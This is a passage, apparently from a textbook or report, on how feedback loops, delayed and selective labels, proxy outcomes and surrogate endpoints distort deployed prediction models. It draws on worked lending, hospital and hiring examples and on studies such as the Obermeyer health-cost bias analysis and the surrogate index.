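The theory so far assumes the developer sees one version's outcomes before fitting the next. The lender with monthly updates and a 24-month horizon sees them 25 versions later. If it always trains on its newest complete cohort, its first 25 versions will all predict 6%, the next 25 will predict 8.4%, and the predictions will reach 9.9% after 100 months. With immediate labels, they would reach 9.9% in four months. Updating more often doesn't speed this up, because all 25 versions in a block learn from loans priced on the same prediction.

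Measuring the feedback also takes longer, because the lender would need three predictions, each 25 months apart, with no drift in between. When it sees defaults rise from 6% to 8.4%, it will probably raise interest rates again, assuming that its borrowers have changed.

In this example, the delay affects how long the versions take to settle but not whether they settle. But the delay makes the hospital's cycle more harmful. If deterioration took a year to show instead of two days, monthly updates would leave flagged patients without early treatment for about a year at a time.

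People can also react late. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) models populations whose response depends on their previous state as well as on the current model. For example, some loan applicants may learn later than others what a new model rewards. In one of the paper's examples, the previous outcome and the current model each influence the next outcome with strength ε. The original condition would allow any ε below 1, but successive model versions settle only if ε is below ½, because the two influences add up.

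They also compare retraining every round with keeping each version until every group has fully reacted to it. Both strategies approach the stable model at similar rates, but waiting requires fewer retrainings. When reactions are slow, updating often may therefore add retraining work without stabilizing the model any sooner.

### Retraining on accepted applicants alone

Feedback of this kind often occurs together with selective labels. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* gives an example in which naive retraining can go very badly even though the model has no influence on the population. Every applicant in the example would repay. Nine in ten have a feature *x* equal to −1, and the rest have +1. The model has one parameter, θ, between 0 and a maximum *B*. It predicts that an applicant will repay with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ*x*)), and the lender approves anyone whose predicted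 probability is at least 50%.

When the model is fit to every applicant's outcome, the best θ is 0, which approves all applicants. If θ starts anywhere above 0, the lender approves only the applicants with +1 and sees that they all repay. The θ that best fits those loans is the largest one allowed, *B*. If *B* is 5, the next version gives the approved tenth of applicants a 99.3% chance of repaying and everyone else 0.7%, and further retraining changes nothing.

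The example is artificial because the model is too simple to give every applicant a high chance. It is still useful as a worst case, since the size of the error depends only on how far the developer lets θ move.

The paper's remedy is to keep refused applicants in the training data. It gives each one a range of possible repayment probabilities and fits the model to a pessimistic loss over that range. The ranges narrow as the lender observes outcomes for similar applicants accepted by any version of the model. This requires the lender to know how much risk can differ between similar applicants.

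The researchers tested this in a lending simulation with 100,000 applicants per round and 400 rounds of retraining, in which each model also changed people's credit scores. Their method came closer than the alternatives to the stable model that a lender with all the labels would reach. Setting the assumed limit on differences 50% too high or too low left the loss unchanged. But a lender with a fixed cutoff can't estimate that limit from approved loans alone, so it would need some random approvals.

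### Evidence from hospitals

In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated successful alarms using a published model based on hospital records. When the model flagged an untreated patient, they changed the record to "treated" with a set probability. If that patient had suffered the bad outcome, they deleted the outcome from the record with a second set probability, which represented the treatment's effectiveness. The measured AUC dropped substantially as the two probabilities approached 1, although the model and its true accuracy stayed the same. In a further simulation, a rise of 16 percentage points in the treatment rate made measured recall about 40% lower than its true value and measured precision about 65% lower.

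In real records, it is harder to tell why a model seems to be failing. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery. Across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011, average predicted mortality rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. The same pattern could appear if a model helped surgeons save high-risk patients. But the original researchers pointed to better anesthesia, surgery and aftercare, which may also have made surgeons more willing to operate.

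*Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) describes a similar ambiguity at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. In the last year of data, readmissions may have begun to fall relative to a model's predictions, which could mean better care or worse calibration. The explanation was clear for another model, which predicts suicidal behavior. The number of patients doctors had to screen to find one case rose from 19 to 136 after the hospital began using the model on a much broader population, but it was 22 among the original population.

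Davis and colleagues warn that retraining a tool on outcomes it has improved may remove the signals that made it useful. Improving outcomes can also lower the tool's measured accuracy, so a company whose change control plan triggers retraining whenever measured accuracy falls could make an effective device worse.

There is less evidence on forecasts that lead doctors to end care, because no one can observe what would have happened had care continued. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,497 patients who were unresponsive after a cardiac arrest and entered one medical center between 2010 and 2022. Nobody knows whether 1,429 of them would have recovered, because doctors withdrew or limited treatment or another fatal event, such as organ failure, occurred first. Counting all of these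 patients as failures to recover would largely teach a model when doctors tend to stop treatment. Instead, the researchers used estimates from three to five experts of each patient's chance of recovery with continued care.

They compared models trained only on the 1,068 known outcomes with models also trained on the experts' estimates. The table shows three of their neural networks. The Brier score is the average squared error of the forecasts, so always predicting 50% would score 0.25.

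| Training | AUC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average gap from experts, unknown outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 points |
| Moderate use of expert estimates | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 points |
| Strong use of expert estimates | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 points |

A hospital that compared these models by AUC would see no difference between them. But the model trained on known outcomes gave patients whose outcomes were unknown far higher chances of recovery than the experts did, probably in part because 68% of the patients with known outcomes had recovered. The model that agreed most with the experts predicted known outcomes worse than always guessing 50% would.

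The experts' estimates are not outcomes either, and the experts may share the pessimism that led colleagues to stop treatment. The study is also retrospective, and no deployed model guided the decisions, so it shows how ending care hides a model's errors but not how often a model's forecast causes care to end.

### Keeping some patients outside the model's influence

Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, argue that updating most clinical models safely requires a hold-out group of patients whose doctors don't see the score. These patients can still receive any treatment, but the score doesn't influence the choice, so their outcomes reflect the risk under ordinary care. The hospital then retrains the model on only these patients' data.

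In the hospital example, a random 10% hold-out would include about 10 patients a month whom the model would have flagged. About four of them would deteriorate, compared with one if their doctors had seen the alarm. The retrained model would still estimate their risk of deteriorating at about 40%, but the hold-out would lead to three extra deteriorations a month.

The main ethical objection to a hold-out group is that doctors have a duty to use information that helps their own patient, and the hold-out patients go without it for the benefit of others. Chislett and colleagues reply that without a hold-out group, the updated score becomes less accurate for everyone, and the harm from underestimated risks keeps growing. Ansari and colleagues find withholding a tool harder to defend once doctors rely on it and it becomes part of standard care.

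Each way of choosing the hold-out group has a drawback. A random sample gives unbiased data, but patients don't consent to it. If whole hospitals or regions form the group, each doctor can treat all patients alike, but the quality of care then depends on where someone lives. Volunteers do consent, but they differ from other patients, so the retrained model may be less accurate for groups that seldom volunteer. Chislett and colleagues also say that a hold-out group may be unjustifiable when the likely harm is serious, even if every patient in it agrees.

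The label delay strengthens the objection to hold-out groups. A high QRISK score can lead a doctor to prescribe statins, so a version retrained on treated patients would underestimate the risk for similar people. A hold-out group could help avoid this, but its members would have to go without scores for the full ten years, and ordinary care would change in the meantime. For an alarm that predicts the next two days, the hospital could pick a new group every week.

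### Recording treatments and adjusting for them

A hospital could also record who received treatment and add that to the model as a feature. Ansari and colleagues warn that this can make the problem worse. Doctors tend to treat the patients they are most worried about, often for reasons that aren't in the data. Treated patients may then do worse than untreated ones with the same recorded features, and the model learns that treatment raises the risk. Chislett and colleagues add that many British health services lack the systems to record treatment decisions, and that a doctor often can't say how much a score influenced the choice to operate.

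Ansari and colleagues propose correcting the measured accuracy by estimating how many bad outcomes the alarms prevented:

true precision = measured precision + (share of all patients saved by the alarm ÷ share of patients flagged)

In the hospital example, the alarm flagged 10% of the 1,000 patients and saved 3%, or 30 patients. Dividing 3% by 10% gives a correction of 30 points, which raises the measured precision from 10% to the true 40%. If the hospital wrongly believed that early treatment prevents only half of deteriorations, it would assume that the alarm had saved 10 patients and would estimate a precision of 20%.

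In simulations, the corrected precision and recall closely followed the true values. However, the method needs a good estimate of the treatment's effect, and no test can confirm that the hospital has recorded everything that influenced its doctors' decisions. The method also assumes that the model affects care only through its alarms and makes one prediction per patient.

A cutoff can help to estimate that effect. Patients just above and just below it are nearly alike, but only those above it get the treatment, so a difference in their outcomes measures what the treatment does. This comparison is called a regression discontinuity design. Frequent updates complicate it because earlier patients' outcomes change the model, which changes later patients' scores. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction models* (Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues,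 2025) addresses this by also calculating the score each patient would have received under the earlier models and cutoffs.

The method was tested in simulated heart-disease prevention programs. One program kept adjusting its cutoff so that it referred about 30% of patients. The method estimated that a referral raised attendance by 24.0 percentage points, close to the true 24.7. For a simulated cholesterol drug, it estimated a reduction of 2.0 mg/dL, with a 95% interval of 1.0 to 3.1. The true reduction was 1.7.

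These estimates apply to patients near the cutoff and may not hold for those at much higher risk. The design also requires treatment to follow the score strictly, but most doctors also use their own judgment.

A lender can measure its influence on outcomes more easily than a hospital can. It could offer its lowest interest rate to a small random share of borrowers, which would cost it some income without withholding anything from them. In the example, 6% of those borrowers would default, compared with 10% of similar borrowers who pay the usual rate. The lender would still have to wait 24 months for the result.

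## Training on a substitute for the real outcome

A proxy label is a record that is quicker or easier to get than the outcome that matters and is used in its place. A lender uses one when it trains a model on early missed payments instead of defaults. A hospital uses one when it can't measure how much care its patients need and trains on what their care costs.

Other imperfect labels are easier to fix than proxy labels. A noisy label records the right outcome with occasional mistakes, as when a clerk marks a repaid loan as a default, and more careful record-keeping would fix it. A provisional label records the right outcome too early, and waiting fixes it. Neither fix works on a proxy label, because it records a different outcome even when it is final and accurate.

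### When the error does harm

Any proxy equals the true outcome plus an error. A model trained on the proxy predicts the average true outcome plus the average error for people with given features. If the average error is the same for everyone, all the predictions are off by the same constant and the ranking is still right. If the average error varies with the features, the model learns that variation as part of the outcome.

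Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, work this out for linear regression. Let β be the coefficients that a regression on the true outcome would give. Then suppose someone could regress the error (the proxy minus the true outcome) on the features and the true outcome together, and call the resulting coefficients α and γ. A regression on the proxy gives

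(1 + γ)β + α

Suppose each chronic illness adds $3,000 a year to the care a patient needs, and distance from the clinic adds nothing. Patients receive only 80% of the care they need, so γ is −0.2. They go without another $50 of care for every mile they live from the clinic, so α is −50 for distance. A model trained on costs will add $2,400 for each illness and subtract $50 for each mile. The smaller figure for illness does little harm, because γ shrinks every coefficient in the same proportion. The $50 makes people who live far away look healthier than they are, and training on more data would only make the estimate of that $50 more precise.

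### Three labels for one hiring model

Suppose an employer wants to find applicants who will do the job well. In one year, 1,000 applicants come from well-known universities and 1,000 others have done a similar job at a small company.

| Label | Known after about | Well-known university | Similar job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewed | 1 month | 200 of 1,000 applicants (20%) | 50 of 1,000 applicants (5%) |
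| Hired | 3 months | 40 of 200 interviewed (20%) | 15 of 50 interviewed (30%) |
| Rated well after two years | 27 months | 20 of 40 hired (50%) | 12 of 15 hired (80%) |

A model trained on interview decisions would learn the recruiters' preferences and score the university applicants four times as high. Training on hires among the people interviewed would reverse the order, but that label also depends on how well applicants interview and whether they are willing to accept the offer. The interview label arrives soonest but can be nearly worthless. In the Fortune 500 company described earlier, scores from a model that imitated the recruiters had almost no relation to who got hired after an interview.

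The rating is closest to the work itself, but it exists for only 55 people and arrives about 27 monthly updates later. With so few people, the 30-point gap between the groups has a margin of error of about 25 points either way. The employer also has to decide how to label people it never interviewed. If it counts them all as failures, 2% of the university applicants and 1.2% of the others were rated well, so even the best of the three labels favors the wrong group.

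*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) also lists supervisors' reviews as a proxy for job performance, which nobody observes directly. A manager who gives better reviews to graduates of his own university would put that preference into the label, which arrives two years late.

### Health cost in place of health need

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes the classic case of a misleading proxy. American health systems use commercial software to choose patients with complex needs for programs that provide extra nursing and appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. The researchers obtained one widely used algorithm's scores from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital, along with the patients' later costs, diagnoses and laboratory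 results.

The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not the patient's race, to predict total medical costs in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients for the program if they were above the 97th percentile, and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration.

The algorithm was nearly unbiased at predicting cost, the label it was trained on. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, care for Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average, and care for White patients $34,059. But Black patients were much sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients, and at any given score they had higher blood pressure and worse-controlled diabetes.

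The error in the proxy caused this. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients. They had less surgery and specialist care, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so the researchers point to other barriers, such as transport, work and child care, and to patients' trust in doctors and doctors' treatment of Black patients. An accurate forecast of costs therefore understated Black patients' needs, even though race was left out of the data.

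To measure the gap, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally sick at the cutoff. This raised the Black share of patients above the cutoff from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained three models that differed only in their label: total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays) and the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The three sets of predictions were highly correlated, but Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. The health system would have lost little by switching to chronic conditions, since the top 3% would still have accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% under the total cost model.

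Human review corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had enrolled patients at random at each score level, and 29.2% if it had enrolled those with the most predicted chronic conditions.

NIHCM's research summary *Can We Improve Racial Equity When Targeting Care Management Programs?* reports that a model combining predicted chronic illnesses with spending cut bias by 84%. Bias here means how many more chronic illnesses Black patients had than White patients with the same score.

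Later work has mostly supported the diagnosis. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) compared how readily a model learns from each racial group's data. Among high-risk patients, the groups differed significantly when the label was cost but not when it was chronic conditions. Among lower-risk patients, they differed with either label. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (2024), a set of consensus recommendations, advises those who publish health data to explain who chose each label and to flag proxies, such as cost used in place of need.

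### Diagnoses depend on care too

The number of chronic conditions is a better label than cost, but a doctor has to diagnose a condition before it enters the record. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017), in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, warn that both the label and the features are measured imperfectly in health data, so a model can reproduce or even magnify existing errors.

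A model that predicts strokes from medical records can mistake frequent care for high risk. A stroke enters the record only if the patient goes to a hospital and a doctor recognizes it. Earlier illnesses, which the model uses as features, also enter the record only through visits and tests. People who see doctors often therefore have more recorded illnesses, and their strokes are more likely to be diagnosed.

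Doctors miss cases more often in some groups of patients than in others. Philip and Ozkaya (2024), in *Disparate Treatment and Outcomes in Emergency Departments*, found that Florida emergency departments were about twice as likely to miss a stroke in a Black patient as in other patients, mostly because doctors tested Black patients less often. They could count the missed strokes because later records can show that a patient had one. Someone training a stroke model could use the same records to correct its labels, but would have to wait for them.

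### When another feature makes predictions worse

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that an extra feature can hurt a model when its training label is a proxy. Developers usually assume otherwise, because they expect a model with enough data to ignore a useless feature.

Their example is predicting crime from arrests. Two people have the same arrest record, but one lives in a heavily policed neighborhood. If neighborhoods hardly affect how much crime people commit, that person has probably committed fewer offenses, because it takes fewer to build up the same record there. That person is more likely than the other to be arrested again, even though they are less likely to offend again.

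Suppose that among people with a certain record, half live in each kind of neighborhood:

| Neighborhood | Will offend again | Police will arrest again | Prediction without neighborhood | Prediction with neighborhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily policed | 35% | 30% | 20% | 30% |
| Lightly policed | 45% | 10% | 20% | 10% |

With the neighborhood included, the model predicts arrests perfectly. But its typical error in predicting offending rises from 21 to 25 points, and it now ranks the less dangerous group as more dangerous.

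The general theorem compares two quantities among people who are alike on all the other features. *V* is the variance that the new feature adds to the predictions, and *C* is the covariance between the new predictions and the true outcome. Adding the feature changes the average squared error by

*V* − 2*C*

If the label is the true outcome, *C* equals *V*, so adding the feature either helps or does nothing. The same holds if the proxy differs from the true outcome only by random noise unrelated to the features. If the proxy's error depends on the features, adding the feature helps only if *C* is more than half of *V*. In the example, *V* is 100 and *C* is −50, so adding the feature raises the squared error by 200, from 425 to 625.

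A developer can calculate *V* from the data but usually not *C*, which depends on outcomes nobody has recorded. The researchers therefore had to simulate the offenses when they analyzed 25,918 people arrested for felonies in an American county. The model did better without the neighborhood if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend again than others of the same age and record, and worse if they were sufficiently more likely to.

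Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict health costs, using a synthetic copy of the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released, and tested them against a measure of health. One model had 150 features, and the other had only the 128 that described current health, without past costs or demographics. Whatever the size of the program, the smaller model found more of the patients who had at least three chronic diseases the next year. It also selected more Black patients for the program.

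This matters for frequently updated models because new versions often add features. If the developer keeps every feature that improves prediction of the proxy, some may make the model worse at predicting the real outcome.

### Correcting the proxy or the treatment effect alone

A decision can change how well the proxy reflects the outcome, as well as the outcome itself. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a patient who, without extra care, has an undiagnosed heart attack. With extra care, the patient would have avoided the heart attack but been wrongly diagnosed with one.

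Guerdan and colleagues reanalyzed the health-cost data. Across all patients, the cost label wrongly marked 37% of those without high medical need as high-need and missed 38% of those with high need. Among patients enrolled in the program, the corresponding rates were 64% and 13%. The researchers attribute the difference to closer supervision, which raises costs. Some of it may have come from how the hospital chose patients, since the algorithm selected people with high predicted costs.

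A simulation compared models that predict what would happen without treatment. The table shows their accuracy in percent for three kinds of error in the proxy among untreated people.

| Model | 40% of true cases missed | 20% wrong in each direction | 40% of non-cases marked as cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 54 | 55 | 47 |
| True outcomes, but ignores treatment | 62 | 60 | 61 |
| Accounts for treatment, but trains on the proxy | 51 | 75 | 62 |
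| Corrects both, error rates known | 74 | 73 | 75 |
| Corrects both, error rates estimated | 69 | 67 | 65 |
| Trained on the true untreated outcomes | 77 | 77 | 77 |

A model that ignored treatment reached only about 61% accuracy, even with perfect labels. Accounting for treatment alone worked very well when the proxy was wrong equally often in both directions, because these errors cancel out at a 50% cutoff. When the proxy only missed cases, accounting for treatment alone did worse than no correction. Correcting for both treatment and proxy errors, using estimated error rates, worked reasonably well in every column. The simulation contains both problems by design, so it shows that partial corrections can fail badly but not how often they do in practice.

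### What frequent retraining adds

Training once on a proxy builds the proxy's error into the model. Retraining every month adds three more risks, and the evidence is stronger for some of them than for others.

Each new version refits the error in the proxy, including any error that earlier versions caused. Suppose two patients have equal needs and the hospital enrolls one of them. The program pays for $1,500 of extra visits and prevents $1,000 of hospital care, so that patient now costs $500 more than the other. The next version, trained on costs, will rank the enrolled patient higher, and the hospital will probably enroll that patient again. Obermeyer and colleagues provide strong evidence that a model reproduces the error in its proxy, and they confirm that such programs increase spending on primary care and home help. But they studied a single algorithm and did not follow it through successive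 versions. The different error rates for enrolled patients are consistent with errors building up but don't prove that they do.

People can also adapt to the proxy. Once applicants work out which words on a résumé lead to interviews, those words stop being a sign of anything else, and a model retrained every month keeps learning from résumés written to score well with the previous version. The best evidence that people respond to models comes from payment fraud, where criminals have strong reasons to find out which payments get through. Job applicants rarely learn why an employer rejected them, so they probably adapt more slowly.

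The last risk is that nobody checks the slow outcome. This happened at the lender that chose 24 monthly versions by their six-month defaults while its final default rate rose. When a developer releases a new version only every few years, the real results of the old version can arrive before the developer chooses the next one.

There is good evidence that organizations judge models by a proxy. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used health-risk algorithms by how accurately they predicted cost. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) write in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that most automated decision systems in areas such as health, justice and education compete on predictive accuracy, with no mechanism to hold them accountable for better outcomes.

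### Checking and correcting a proxy

The most direct remedy is to collect the true outcome for a small sample. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues note that a sample too small to train on can still show which features help. It can also be used to measure the proxy's error. Suppose a hospital fully examined 200 patients from each of two groups and found that its proxy missed 20% of the serious cases in one group and 40% in the other. To estimate that gap to within roughly 9 percentage points, it would need about 200 serious cases per group, not just 200 patients.

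The lender can use its newest complete cohort, which is 24 months old, to check whether a feature that helps predict early missed payments also helps predict defaults. This avoids waiting years for even a small new sample of outcomes. The result will be out of date if the link between early missed payments and defaults has changed, and it covers only the people the lender approved.

Using several proxies takes fewer resources. The correlated models in the hospital study selected groups with very different shares of Black patients, so disagreement between proxies can serve as an early warning. The 84% reduction in bias suggests that combining proxies can work well, but only if their errors differ. Costs and diagnoses both understate the needs of people who rarely see a doctor, so no weighting of the two will reveal those needs.

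A measurement model treats the true outcome as unknown and describes how the proxy arises from it. In their diabetes example, Mikhaeil and colleagues assume that uninsured people need more severe symptoms before a doctor diagnoses them, and they set the size of that difference using public health research on how common the disease is. As a simplified example, suppose doctors have diagnosed 80% of diabetics with insurance and 50% of those without. Diagnosis rates of 8% and 5% then both correspond to a true rate of 10%.

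The answer depends on those percentages, which can't be estimated from the diagnosis data alone. If doctors had found 60% of uninsured diabetics, the true rate in that group would be 8.3%. Mikhaeil and colleagues recommend varying such assumptions when outside knowledge is weak, to see how much the predictions change. In the arrest example, they report that a measurement model did better than either including the neighborhood or leaving it out, though the data were simulated by a process they knew.

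Estimating the error rates from the data requires assumptions that can fail unnoticed. One common method assumes that some people are certain to have the outcome, so if the highest predicted risk is 85%, it estimates that the proxy misses 15% of cases. When Guerdan and colleagues tried this on data from Oregon's health insurance lottery, the highest true risk was about 85%, so the method overestimated how many cases the proxy missed and gave poor estimates of the insurance's effect. The method did well when they replaced that assumption with the known overall rate of the outcome, which a hospital or lender could often take from a survey or an older cohort.

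## Estimating long-run effects from short-run measures

A proxy label replaces the outcome that a model predicts. Lenders, doctors and companies also need to know how a change, such as new loan terms, a different drug or a reordered feed, will affect a long-run outcome. They estimate that effect from a short-run measure called a surrogate. A measure that predicts the outcome very well can still be a poor surrogate.

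### Two loan offers

Suppose 10% of a lender's borrowers miss a payment in the first six months. Of these, 40% default within 24 months, compared with 5% of the others. The lender tries two new offers on random groups of borrowers. One adds a reminder before every payment. The other halves the first six installments and adds the difference to later ones. Both offers cut early missed payments by half.

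| Offer | Missed an early payment | Default rate if missed | Default rate if not missed | Forecast default rate | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loan | 10% | 40% | 5% | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| Reminders | 5% | 75% | 5% | 6.75% | 8.5% |
| Smaller first installments | 5% | 40% | 8% | 6.75% | 9.6% |

The forecast applies the ordinary loan's rates of 40% and 5% to each group's early payments. It is too low for both offers, but for different reasons.

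On ordinary loans, half the people who miss an early payment are short of money, and 75% of that half default. The other half forgot to pay, and they default as rarely as borrowers who pay on time. Reminders help only the forgetful, so they reduce missed payments but not defaults. Smaller first installments let people who can't afford the loan get through the first six months, and more of them default later. In all three groups, a borrower who misses an early payment is at least five times as likely to default as one who doesn't. Yet a lender that relied on early payments to judge these changes would launch the smaller installments and raise its default rate.

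### Prentice's condition

Medical researchers face the same problem when they judge a cancer drug by whether tumors shrink instead of waiting to see how long patients live. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition under which a measure is a surrogate only if testing whether the treatment affects it is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true outcome.

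To make this practical, he required that the measure predict the outcome and that the treatment make no further difference once the measure is known:

P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

Neither loan offer meets this condition. Among borrowers who missed an early payment, 40% default on an ordinary loan and 75% on a loan with reminders. Among those who missed none, 5% default on an ordinary loan and 8% on a loan with smaller first installments.

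Whether a short-run measure is a valid surrogate also depends on the treatment. Prentice's example is blood pressure, which might work as a surrogate for heart disease when researchers compare drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not when they compare drugs that lower cholesterol. The treatment also matters when the short-run measure is an early count of the outcome itself. Deaths in the first two years can replace total deaths only if the treatment has no effect on the death rate after that.

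Defining the surrogate can also be hard. Prentice discusses judging breast cancer screening programs by diagnoses of advanced cancer instead of deaths from the disease. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that women without advanced cancer have almost no risk of dying from breast cancer. It also has to be narrow enough that women with advanced cancer face the same risk whether or not they were screened. Broadening the definition helps meet the first requirement but makes the second harder to meet.

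### Heart drugs that worked on the surrogate

People who have many extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether drugs that suppress these beats would save lives. It enrolled patients who had at least six extra beats an hour and randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo only after showing that a drug could suppress the beats, so the drugs had already worked by that short-run measure before randomization.

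The researchers stopped two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, early. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to Journal Watch, a digest of medical research. Heart rhythm problems, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. The researchers could not explain how the drugs caused the extra deaths.

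Both drugs would have looked successful in a trial that measured only extra heartbeats. CAST is strong evidence because it randomly assigned patients and counted deaths, but it covers a narrow group. The review *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have wrongly applied the result to heart conditions the trial did not study.

### The surrogate index

Economists often want to know a program's effect on outcomes such as lifetime earnings, for which no single early measure is likely to meet Prentice's condition. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measures into one forecast. They use two data sets, and neither contains everything:

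| Data | Treatment | Early measures | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment | Known | Known | Not known yet |
| Older records | Not known | Known | Known |

The method has three steps:

1. In the older records, fit a model that predicts the long-run outcome from the early measures and from features known before the treatment. Its prediction is the surrogate index.
2. Use the model to predict the long-run outcome of each person in the experiment.
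3. Subtract the average prediction in the control group from the average in the treated group. With random assignment, the difference is the estimated long-run effect.

If the model is linear, the analyst can multiply the treatment's effect on each measure by that measure's coefficient and add the results. Suppose smaller classes raise math scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. If each math point adds 1 percentage point to the chance of finishing high school and each reading point adds 0.5, the estimated effect is 4 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 5 percentage points.

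Using several short-run measures reduces the risk of being misled by a treatment that improves one of them without improving the long-run outcome. In an example from Athey and colleagues, clicks may predict purchases when ads are informative, but a misleading ad can attract clicks from people with no interest in the product. Also measuring the time people spend on the seller's website would reveal part of the problem.

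### Three assumptions

The estimate is correct if three assumptions hold:

- Unconfoundedness: nothing unrecorded affects both who gets the treatment and how they do. Random assignment ensures this. If caseworkers chose the most motivated people for a training program instead, even its estimated effect on the early measures would be wrong.
- Surrogacy: Prentice's condition holds for the early measures taken together.
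- Comparability: people with the same early measures and features have the same distribution of long-run outcomes in the experiment as in the older records.

Athey and colleagues also calculate the error when surrogacy or comparability fails. Leaving out the features for simplicity, let *q* be the share of people in the experiment who get the treatment, and *r* that share among people with particular early measures. The true effect minus the estimate is the sum of two terms:

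surrogacy error = average of *D* × *r*(1 − *r*) / [*q*(1 − *q*)]

comparability error = average of *G* × (*r* − *q*) / [*q*(1 − *q*)]

*D* is the direct effect, the difference in outcome between treated and untreated people who have the same early measures. *G* is the difference in average outcome between the experiment and the older records for people with the same early measures. If the treatment barely changes the early measures, *r* is close to *q*, so the comparability error is small.

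Suppose the lender gives half the borrowers in a test smaller first installments and the other half ordinary loans. The index, fitted to ordinary loans, estimates that the offer lowers defaults by 1.75 percentage points. The offer actually raises them by 1.1 points, so the error is 2.85 points. About 2.77 points are surrogacy error, which comes from the offer's three-point direct effect on defaults among borrowers who missed no early payment. The remaining 0.08 is comparability error, because the older records contain no loans with smaller first installments.

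The lender could make this calculation only after the test loans had matured. Until then, no data set would contain both the treatment and the outcome, so the lender could not test either assumption.

Hung and Chen (2026), in *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, show how to correct for some hidden causes, such as ability, that affect both early results and later earnings. Their method needs extra records that reflect the hidden cause, such as test scores from before a training program. For Job Corps, an American training program, its estimates came close to the experimental results in cases where the standard index was biased. The method still assumes that the treatment affects the long-run outcome only through the early results, so it could have helped with the reminders but not with the smaller installments.

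### Nine years of employment from six quarters

Athey and colleagues tested their index on Greater Avenues to Independence, a California program of the late 1980s that helped people on welfare find work. The experiment in Riverside County assigned 4,405 people to the program and 1,040 to a control group, and researchers followed them for nine years. The program raised the average employment rate over that period by 6.4 percentage points.

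To recreate the problem, they set aside Riverside's long-run results. For the older records, they used 13,725 people from the program's trials in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, ignoring who had received the treatment. They estimated the nine-year effect from different amounts of early data on employment, earnings and welfare payments. The table compares, in percentage points, the index with using the average effect so far.

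| Quarters of data | Average effect so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

The program's effect was large at first and then faded, so the average effect so far was much too high as an estimate of the long-run effect. With six quarters of data, the index came close to the true 6.4 points, and Athey and colleagues report standard errors 35% smaller than those from waiting the full nine years. The index is more precise because it replaces each person's actual outcome with a prediction, which leaves out variation that the early measures can't explain.

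This was a favorable test. The older records came from the same program in the same years, but an analyst fitting a nine-year index today would need early measures that are at least nine years old. If the relationship between early and later employment has changed since then, the estimate would be biased. The researchers could also check their estimates against the actual long-run results. Without those results, an analyst who stopped after three quarters would have underestimated the effect by a third and had no way to detect the error.

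Athey and colleagues had the full data, so they could also test their assumptions. With six quarters of data, they found no significant direct effect of the program, which is consistent with surrogacy. But comparability failed, since people in Riverside worked about 1.1 percentage points less over the nine years than people elsewhere with the same early records. The estimate was still close. The same data are consistent with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points if surrogacy is not assumed, and from −7.6 to +19.4 points if comparability is not assumed.

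### Nine trials with known results

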